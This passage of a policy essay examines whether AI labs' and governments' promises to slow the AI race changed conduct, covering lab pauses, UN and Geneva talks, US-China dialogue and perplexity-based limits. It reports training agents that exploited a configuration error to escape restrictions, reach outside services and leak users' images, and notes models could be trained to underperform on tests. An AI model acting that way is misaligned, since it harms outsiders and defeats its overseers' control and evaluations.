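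Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a more direct cause: a research model had used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that describes what may be the same event in more detail. In that account, an agent in training on a search task found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, and users' images leaked as a result.

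OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to "hit pause" again. It had resumed by 24 October, after about four weeks, having decided for itself that it had met its own condition.

*OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (BFM.ru, 2026) reports that experts who spoke to the Russian business radio station did not believe OpenAI was ready to give its competitors time, and suspected that publicity played a part. Publicity could explain the announcement, but it less convincingly explains four weeks without training. A company also has commercial reasons to stop a system that keeps breaking into other people's websites, so the September pause is good evidence that OpenAI will stop when something goes wrong but weak evidence that it keeps promises.

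In November, Altman and Brockman discussed the pause again in an essay that proposed shared limits on AI. According to 凤凰网, they said the pause had done real harm to OpenAI's competitive position. They called for common safety standards so that more cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage. While OpenAI waited, it could not know whether its rivals were meeting the standard it had set for itself. A company in that position may lose weeks of progress to a competitor that is running the same risks but hasn't noticed or disclosed them.

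In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman still see value in commercial competition. They write that it "drives progress, gives people choice" and helps to prevent a concentration of power. They want minimum standards for the race, but they also consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

#### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic was the second leading company to reveal a pause in some advanced training, as Nolan (2026) reported on 2 September in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI had described its first pause about two weeks earlier. Both companies had just learned that agents could escape their instructions and attack outsiders, and that alone could explain why both paused. The sequence therefore doesn't show that one company's restraint encouraged the other's, which is what an assurance game would predict.

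Anthropic's second delay is harder to attribute to an accident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents".

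Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, six weeks is half of its lead. Anthropic also moved more than a hundred staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). This may set back its capability research more than the delay does, because those staff will still be away from it after January.

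This case also calls for caution. Anthropic delayed one stage of work on one model and continued the rest of its business. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that asked Congress for rules, the second part of a call for a slowdown that began in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A delay makes such a request more credible, so the company benefited from it. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November.

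Still, this is the clearest case of a frontier developer slowing down at a real cost without an accident forcing it to. Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause, so the promise can't have been necessary for the restraint. But years of writing safety policies may have produced managers who considered restraint and staff who expected it of them.

### Which promises made a difference

| Promise | What happened when it became costly | Judgement |
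|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | No rival ever qualified in OpenAI's eyes, and the promise is missing from its 2026 principles | Untested, probably dormant |
| OpenAI's 20 per cent for safety research, 2023 | The team reportedly never got it, and OpenAI dissolved the team | Broken in substance |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Uneven disclosure, very little on security | Mostly paperwork |
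| Anthropic's safeguards for dangerous models, 2023 | Applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, after a late change to the security standard | Changed conduct |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Withdrawn in February 2026, with competition as one reason | Rewritten |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Twelve of twenty signatories published a framework | Changed paperwork |
| OpenAI's threshold for hacking ability, 2025 | Contributed to a pause in August 2026, after an attack by its agents | Probably changed conduct |

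The two promises that changed what a company did with a model were specific. Each tied a measurable ability of the model to a safeguard or a delay, so staff who ran the tests could point to a result and a rule. Each also required steps the company could take alone and without too much disruption, such as adding a filter or delaying a run for some weeks.

Anthropic's promise to pause was also specific, which suggests that detail is not enough to make a promise hold. It required the company to accept an unlimited delay while its rivals continued, and the company dropped it before any delay came. The competitor clauses arose for the same reason. In each case, a developer considered how far an unconditional promise might put it behind careless rivals and decided in advance not to accept that risk.

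None of the companies appears to have changed its behaviour because of a general clause against racing, in the Beijing principles or anywhere else. Such an influence would be hard to detect, since managers may remember a principle without citing it. But when OpenAI and Anthropic explained their pauses, they wrote about security, alignment and particular incidents. They mentioned the race mainly to explain why stopping was difficult.

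## What governments did after making promises

Governments are harder to judge than companies because they keep most of their military AI programmes secret, but their votes, endorsements, parades and new military commands are public. A government can endorse a non-binding text without changing what it does, so refusals are more informative than endorsements. A government that rejects a text without penalties probably expects even that text to constrain it, or wants to show others that it won't accept constraints.

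### Endorsements and votes

Around sixty governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the first REAIM document on military AI in The Hague in February 2023. About as many endorsed the second, in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the outcome document, and both the United States and China declined. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among the 35.

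The A Coruña text's list of practical measures may have put some governments off, and delegates told Reuters that strained relations between Washington and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign anything together. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told the agency that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

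The United States also went from supporting to opposing UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and AI. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reports that a UN committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with the United States in favour. China abstained, and Russia and India voted against, according to Computer Weekly. The United States also voted for the 2024 resolution on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association. In December 2025 it voted against all three AI resolutions listed in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

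| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| US political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Led it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, 2023 | For | Abstained | Against |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | For | For | Against |
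| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Against | Presumably for | Against |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Not against | Against |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Declined | Declined | Did not endorse |

The United Nations names the five countries that voted against and the five that abstained in the 2025 vote on military AI. China is not among them, so it either voted in favour or didn't vote. In the vote on nuclear command, 44 countries abstained, and the United Nations does not name them.

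The American vote against the resolution on nuclear command is probably the least revealing of the three, though it looks the worst. The resolution demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Britain and France also voted against it, although all three countries had said in 2022 that they would keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The resolution covers whole systems of command, control and communications, not just the decision to launch. It also applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", wording that nuclear-armed states tend to dislike. The vote is therefore poor evidence that the United States means to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

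The vote on military AI is harder to excuse, because the resolution only arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier, and the main change since then was a new administration.

### China's papers and China's army

In a 2021 paper, China's foreign ministry asked states not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, and in a 2025 paper it asked them to prevent an arms race. In his report to the Communist Party congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. In September 2025 the army paraded uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots through Beijing.

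In April 2018 Chinese diplomats in Geneva said they wanted a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. The Chinese air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms the same day, as the analyst Elsa Kania pointed out at the time.

China later defined the weapons it considers unacceptable so narrowly that few armies would want a weapon that met the definition. Its 2022 paper listed five features of these weapons: they are lethal, no person controls them at any stage, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. A drone that picks and attacks its own targets would seem to be acceptable if its operator can still switch it off. A ban based on this definition would do little to prevent an arms race, since armies could keep building most of the autonomous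 weapons they are working on now.

None of this breaks the promises in China's papers, which allow advanced weapons for legitimate defence and rule out only an "absolute" advantage. In votes, China has likewise supported general discussion of military AI but abstained in 2023 and 2025 on autonomous weapons, which its army is developing.

No Chinese military project is known to have ended or slowed because of the papers. The army does not publish its decisions, so this is weaker evidence that the papers had no effect than it would otherwise be. China might have built more without the papers, but there is no particular reason to think so.

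### The American declaration and what followed

More than fifty countries eventually endorsed the political declaration that the United States launched in 2023. It called for testing systems, training staff and obeying the law. Much of this was already Pentagon policy, which since 2012 had required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. American compliance would therefore be weak evidence of the declaration's influence. Any effect is more likely to show in the other countries that endorsed it, some of which had no such rules.

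The declaration did not slow the American build-up, even under the administration that wrote it. In August 2023, between the declaration's first and final versions, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said the aim was to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. Replicator is some of the best public evidence that the United States was reacting to China, though more to the size of China's forces than to their AI. It reportedly delivered hundreds of systems by its deadline, not thousands, because of problems with production and software. Nothing suggests that the declaration caused the shortfall.

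The Trump administration went further. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated in an order that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", which is difficult to reconcile with a declaration that asks for rigorous testing. His defenders could say that each state decides for itself how much testing is enough, and that soldiers may die because a useful system arrived late. The declaration does not rule out these arguments, because it sets no minimum level of testing.

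The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). In December, DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) described a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. It seems the Pentagon decided on the command in October but has not finished building it.

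The command is meant to unite the Pentagon's drone efforts. It does not breach the 2023 declaration, which sets no limit on numbers or speed. It might make compliance easier, because one headquarters can apply a testing standard more consistently than dozens of separate offices. But the US government is preparing a permanent command for autonomous warfare, so it clearly doesn't expect its own declaration to keep such warfare small.

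### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

Governments that warn of an arms race had a chance to accept rules in November 2026, at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. A majority of the convention's 128 parties hoped to start negotiating a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons there. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

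Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November governments gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. They will not decide whether the instrument is binding until the draft is finished. The experts are due to report about a year after the American command is supposed to start work.

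The opposition came mainly from Russia and the United States. Russia contended that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. It objected to the agenda on the first day and kept observers, including the European Union, out of the formal sessions, so the talks continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc. Jurist reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Seven of them led the effort: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

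Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text became vaguer during the last night. On Friday afternoon, the draft proposed a "framework protocol", which would have been binding law. Around midnight, supporters of a treaty accepted "an instrument" instead. At about two in the morning, the draft still asked states to "negotiate" this instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

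Abiri explains vague texts by arguing that governments afraid of falling behind sign only what leaves them free to act. That explanation fits this night quite well. The drafters had a more precise sentence on the screen but gave it up because a government with a veto would not accept it. So a race clause may sometimes be vague because of a disagreement that better drafting could not have resolved.

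Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel opposed binding rules, as Russia and the United States did, Stanciuc reports. Britain and South Korea had both endorsed the A Coruña document nine months earlier, and South Korea had hosted the Seoul summit. They may have had an honest reason, because a binding rule that Russia ignored would restrain only the countries that obey rules. Still, Britain and South Korea's opposition is awkward for defenders of soft law, who expect a voluntary text to prepare its supporters for a binding one.

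Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the decision as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks, but the International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the outcome. Both reactions are reasonable. The parties have agreed for the first time to write something, but Russia and the United States will each still have a veto in 2028.

The consensus rule does not always prevent new law. In 1995 the convention's parties banned blinding laser weapons before any army had widely used them. Few armies thought they needed such lasers, whereas both sides in Ukraine already use drones that can attack without explicit human approval. As drafting continues, more armies will own weapons that a strict rule would force them to scrap.

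Even a binding agreement would not necessarily prevent an arms race. The Geneva discussion mainly concerned human control and the laws of war, not how many weapons an army may build. A protocol would slow the race only by making certain weapons illegal or more expensive to build.

### Talks between the United States and China

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI. Officials met only once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

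The best-known result of that period came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is far more specific than most race clauses, because it applies to two governments and one decision. But neither government had said it wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and leaders rarely want to give away their greatest power, so they gave up nothing by making the promise. It would also be very hard to check, since no nuclear power lets a rival inspect the software in its command system.

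The statement could still be useful if an AI system became so fast at detecting missiles that generals began to trust it over their own judgement. An officer who objected could then cite the president's promise. This benefit is modest and has nothing to do with how quickly either country develops AI.

#### From the May summit to an incident channel

Official talks on AI resumed under President Trump, who met Xi at a summit in May 2026. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" from AI with China. This was a change of emphasis for Bessent, who had written that the real threat to AI safety was another country setting the global standard.

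Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, ahead of another summit between Trump and Xi, and called the talks on trade and AI successful (The Korea Times, 2026, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*). Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI under their trade consultation mechanism (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). The two countries had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024, so this was the first dialogue only within that mechanism.

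The advantage of putting AI into trade talks is that the officials involved are senior, they meet often, and both governments want the meetings to continue. The drawback is that either government could trade away AI safety for concessions on tariffs or chip licences, and that discussions of AI could stop along with everything else when the two countries quarrel. China did something similar in July 2024, when it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

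Later in September, in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. In a Caixin commentary of 24 November 2026, Abiri argues that they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This is a good suggestion, but the talks still have far to go, because a rule on release would be their first result to affect what companies do with their models.

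EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted the channel to let either side send a prompt warning of a serious incident involving its own models. Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, how serious an incident has to be to warrant an alert, or what would happen after one.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had been launched, but he may have been referring to the September agreement. EconoTimes still described the talks as forthcoming on 17 November, as did Caixin on 24 November. Neither government appears to have announced a result by 5 December. They may have met without publicity, or the round may have been postponed.

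#### What the channel could do

Nothing the two governments have announced requires any company to slow down its AI development, run an extra test or build a smaller model.

An incident channel could still make a race less dangerous. Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent, much as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the agent breaks into a Chinese power company. The Chinese government might mistake this for an attack by the American government and retaliate. A warning through the channel within a few hours could prevent that. In Richardson's terms, the warning would weaken China's reaction to an accident.

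The channel relies on the country where an incident starts to report it. By sending a warning, that country admits a failure and may also reveal that a company has a model powerful enough to cause such an incident. Governments will be most tempted to keep quiet when the model is secret and far ahead of anything the rival has, which is when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. The channel will probably work best for attacks that the other side has already noticed, because the sender then has less to hide and more to gain by explaining quickly.

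Repeated messages through the channel could help each government judge whether to trust the other's reports. If the United States honestly reported three minor incidents and China later confirmed them from its own information, China would have some reason to believe a fourth report. Such a record takes years to build, and there is no public sign yet that either side has sent a message.

### Two older cases of restraint without inspection

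Governments have sometimes held back for years after making only public declarations, with no inspectors. Nuclear testing and anti-satellite missiles are useful comparisons for AI because rivals could see whether anyone had broken the promise. AI developers and armies can't yet check on each other in this way, which puts promises about AI at a disadvantage.

#### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

The United States and Britain stopped nuclear tests in the autumn of 1958, when negotiations on a permanent ban began. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November and then stopped too. The three governments had not agreed on inspections, and much of the negotiation was about how many to allow. But large explosions are hard to hide, because seismographs pick up the shock and aircraft can collect radioactive dust from tests in the atmosphere.

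The pause in nuclear testing lasted almost three years, longer than the promise that began it. In December 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound, although it would give notice before testing again. The country then went another twenty months without a nuclear test, though its weapons scientists secretly carried out a few dozen experiments with tiny nuclear yields. Those experiments show how people push the limits of a promise when nobody can check whether they are keeping it. With the formal pledge gone, the United States most likely held off testing because the public feared fallout and because it did not want to be the side that wrecked the negotiations.

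The Soviet Union ended the pause on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis. It had said it would not resume nuclear testing unless the Western powers did, and it pointed to France, an American ally that had begun testing in February 1960 and had never joined the pause. Like a competitor clause, the Soviet promise depended on what others did, and the Soviet government decided for itself whether the condition was met.

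The first Soviet explosion became known almost immediately, but the preparations had taken months and stayed secret. Within two months the Soviet Union had carried out dozens of tests, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest human-made explosion ever. The United States resumed underground tests after two weeks but was not ready for a major series in the atmosphere until April 1962. Detecting a breach quickly is therefore not enough if a rival can gain a lead of months by preparing in secret. A company could prepare a large training run this way, and an army could prepare to mass-produce drones.

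In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They largely kept it, and fallout dropped. But the arms race went on, because they moved their tests underground. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

#### Anti-satellite missiles since 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. The test created more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and the crew of the International Space Station had to take shelter. The following April the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of this kind. More than thirty countries have since made the same promise, and in December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make it.

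No country destroyed another satellite in a missile test in the three years after the American pledge, which had no inspections. This is limited evidence that the pledge worked, because only four countries have ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, and the United States is the only one of them that made the pledge. Of the other three, China and Russia voted against the UN resolution, and India abstained.

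Three countries with the ability to test refused to promise, and none of them tested during those years either. They provide a comparison group, which is usually missing when people try to judge a promise, and they show that the pledge can't explain most of the restraint. A better explanation is that these three countries and the United States had already shown that their missiles work, and that debris threatens the satellites of whoever makes it. The United States has by far the most satellites, so it had the most to lose from another test and the least reason to carry one out.

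The pledge may matter more in future, because a fifth country considering such a test would now face criticism from more than thirty governments that have promised not to carry one out. That remains a guess until a country is seriously tempted to test.

The record on space weapons is also a warning about general language against arms races, because China, Russia and the United States can all sincerely say they oppose one in space while supporting different bans. In 2008 China and Russia proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for work on an updated version. The same day, the United Nations reports, it adopted a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space by 177 votes to 2, with only the United States and Israel opposed. China, however, had destroyed a satellite in 2007, before proposing the treaty, and later voted against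 the call to stop such tests. The draft treaty does not specifically ban developing or testing missiles launched from the ground. China and Russia support a ban on weapons they fear from the United States, while the United States supports a ban on tests it no longer needs.

### What the declarations can take credit for

Declarations have probably had the most effect on diplomacy. The REAIM summits gave defence ministries a reason to discuss military AI as a whole, and the General Assembly's resolutions led directly to the exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Officials who meet regularly learn which of their counterparts to call in a crisis. These contacts are more valuable if the greatest danger is accidental war than if it is the speed of development.

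There is much less evidence that declarations have changed what states build. Neither the United States nor China is known to have cancelled, delayed or reduced a military AI programme because of a declaration. A sceptic could say the same of most peacetime promises, and defence ministries seldom explain why they decided not to start a project. But the available public evidence shows expansion: Chinese parades, Replicator, and then a new American command.

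Self-interest is enough to explain most of the restraint. Leaders want to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves, and countries with satellites have their own reasons to avoid making debris. Declarations can still help. As in an assurance game, governments that already have a reason to hold back can announce it to others who might otherwise prepare for the worst. This works badly when one side still wants the weapon, as the Soviet Union did in 1961.

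Treaties work better than voluntary promises, mainly because they make it harder for states to leave quietly. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, because they feared Russia. The treaty could not stop them, but it required them to give six months' notice and explain their reasons, so both their allies and Russia knew in advance. By contrast, the United States could drop out of the REAIM process without notice or explanation by not endorsing the document in A Coruña.

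## What the principle would need in order to bind anyone

In an essay for OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on common limits to how capable their systems may become. Their two principles are that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

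The proposal answers two of the five questions asked of the Beijing clause. It would have every frontier developer stop at a threshold until they can show that going further is safe. But Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to one that did not. OpenAI has at least suggested a unit for measuring the limit, which no race clause in the earlier declarations does. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes therefore seems too harsh in dismissing the essay as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

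### Perplexity as a yardstick

The suggested unit is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, a model learns to give each possible next token a probability. If it gives the N correct tokens of a test text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

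perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely words. A model that gives half of the correct tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4, because perplexity is calculated from the average logarithm of the probabilities. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that developers promise not to go below. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the pretraining loss.

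OpenAI's chief scientist made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published eight days before the essay. Pachocki argues for tracking progress in prediction because most techniques for building AI systems only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Under the proposal, developers would commit to common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone.

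Perplexity can reveal changes in the pace of progress that ordinary tests miss once models score close to full marks. Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since. This means perplexity was falling by about 2 per cent a year and is now falling by about 14 per cent a year.

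#### Why two developers' scores are hard to compare

The score depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a sentence of 24 characters, and each gives the whole sentence a probability of 1 in 4,096. Their perplexities still differ if they use different tokens:

| Tokens in the sentence | Perplexity | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.5 |
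| 6 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

A developer could double its model's perplexity by splitting the same text into six long tokens instead of twelve short ones, without making the model less capable. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, treats this as a serious obstacle to using perplexity as a threshold. The obstacle is fairly easy to remove, though, because the negotiators could average the loss over characters instead of tokens, as in the last column.

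Choosing the test text is a harder problem. Code is more repetitive than poetry, so the same model will usually score better on code. A model also scores better on text that resembles its training data, and much better on text it has already seen. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, which it can't realistically share with Anthropic or Google. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that OpenAI admitted the sample was small, and reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement.

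A shared limit would therefore need a shared text that no developer had trained on. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could assemble one quite easily. The third party would have to keep the text secret and replace it regularly, because a developer that obtained it could work out exactly how to score just above the limit.

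### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own pretraining losses and offered to work with others on shared measures, but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The measure covers only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warnings that a limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

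OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could still have built nearly everything it released up to late 2025, including its reasoning models.

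Developers could also game the measure by making a model look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that assigns a probability of zero to any token containing the letter Z, which makes its perplexity on ordinary text infinite. An auditor would spot that at once, but a milder version could work. If a developer trained its model to give one correct token in a hundred a probability of one in a billion, the logarithm of its perplexity would rise by about 0.2, enough to hide more than a year of progress at OpenAI's recent pace.

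The push towards reinforcement learning may be the most serious drawback, because it has its own alignment problems. Larsen and colleagues think further reinforcement learning on today's pretrained models could plausibly produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even smarter systems without breaking the limit.

Better training methods that developers found during the wait would accumulate unused, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the ideas, could use them all at once and return close to the original trend. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal on balance, because a delay gives safety researchers time even if faster progress follows, and because developers could add other limits later. Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure leaves out progress after pretraining.

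Kaplan's and Pachocki's positions seem similar. Pachocki wants limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and Kaplan wants any complete system to make up for perplexity's drawbacks. The obvious compromise is to test the finished system as well as the pretrained model. That would cover most of what perplexity doesn't measure, although a developer could still train a model to do badly on the tests.

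### The accord signed at the White House

Two months earlier, on 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is much more specific about checking. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent board members oversees them all.

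The accord sets no limit on how fast a company may go, no standard for how much safety is enough, and no penalty. An auditor can confirm that a company's monitoring works as intended even if the company designed it to do very little. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

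Rivals would also learn little from the audits, because the auditors report to the board of the company they examine. If Google's auditor found that Google was being very careful, OpenAI would not learn of it, and might go on cutting corners for fear that Google would get ahead, even though Google had slowed down.

The accord could still lead to something stronger. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity as part of that work. Two of the people most involved already disagree about whether anything should follow. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

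### Laws and treaties

A court can punish a company that breaks a law, whereas every voluntary text leaves open what happens to a company that breaks it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei again asked Congress to regulate all frontier companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The requirement matters because a willing developer can change its mind, as Anthropic has already done.

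A federal law would stop careful American companies from losing ground to careless domestic rivals. It would not bind Chinese developers, so people who want to win the race would object to it. Critics can also object that Amodei is proposing rules for Anthropic's competitors. Terry reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already answers all five questions, though stopping a race is not its purpose. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act covers models placed on the European market, so its main gap is that it largely misses a model that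 an American company uses only in its own research.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, so the government could act before anyone had built a superintelligence. Because this threshold is based on what a system can do, better training methods do not make it obsolete. But it is hard to choose traits that dangerous systems have and ordinary ones lack. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar's priority for the next Congress is now a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Congress has not passed the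 bill.

| Text | Whom does it bind? | To what conduct? | From what threshold? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's essay, 2026 | Frontier developers that agree | Stopping until safeguards are sufficient | Perhaps perplexity, with no number | No one | Nothing |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies | Monitoring and auditing models | "Frontier" models | An outside auditor, reporting to the board | Nothing |
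| EU AI Act, 2024 | Developers that sell in the EU | Testing, reducing risks, reporting incidents | 10²⁵ calculations | The European Commission | Fines |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 bill | Developers under US law | Not building certain systems | Superintelligence or listed traits | Federal officials | Legal penalties |

Only a treaty or matching national laws could bind both American and Chinese developers. Britain, which chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, is reportedly planning an AI compact there. The G20 is a sensible place to start because it includes the United States and China. But its declarations are not legally binding and it has no inspectors. A G20 compact would therefore have the same weaknesses as the earlier declarations unless governments created a separate body to check compliance, and that body could check only what outsiders can see.

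### What outsiders could check

Advanced AI chips are the easiest thing to count. Only a handful of companies make them, the chips are expensive, and frontier developers keep tens of thousands together in buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity and are visible to satellites. An inspector could compare the manufacturers' sales records with the chips in a data centre. Smuggling and renting chips abroad would make the count less accurate, but a company would struggle to hide a hundred thousand chips.

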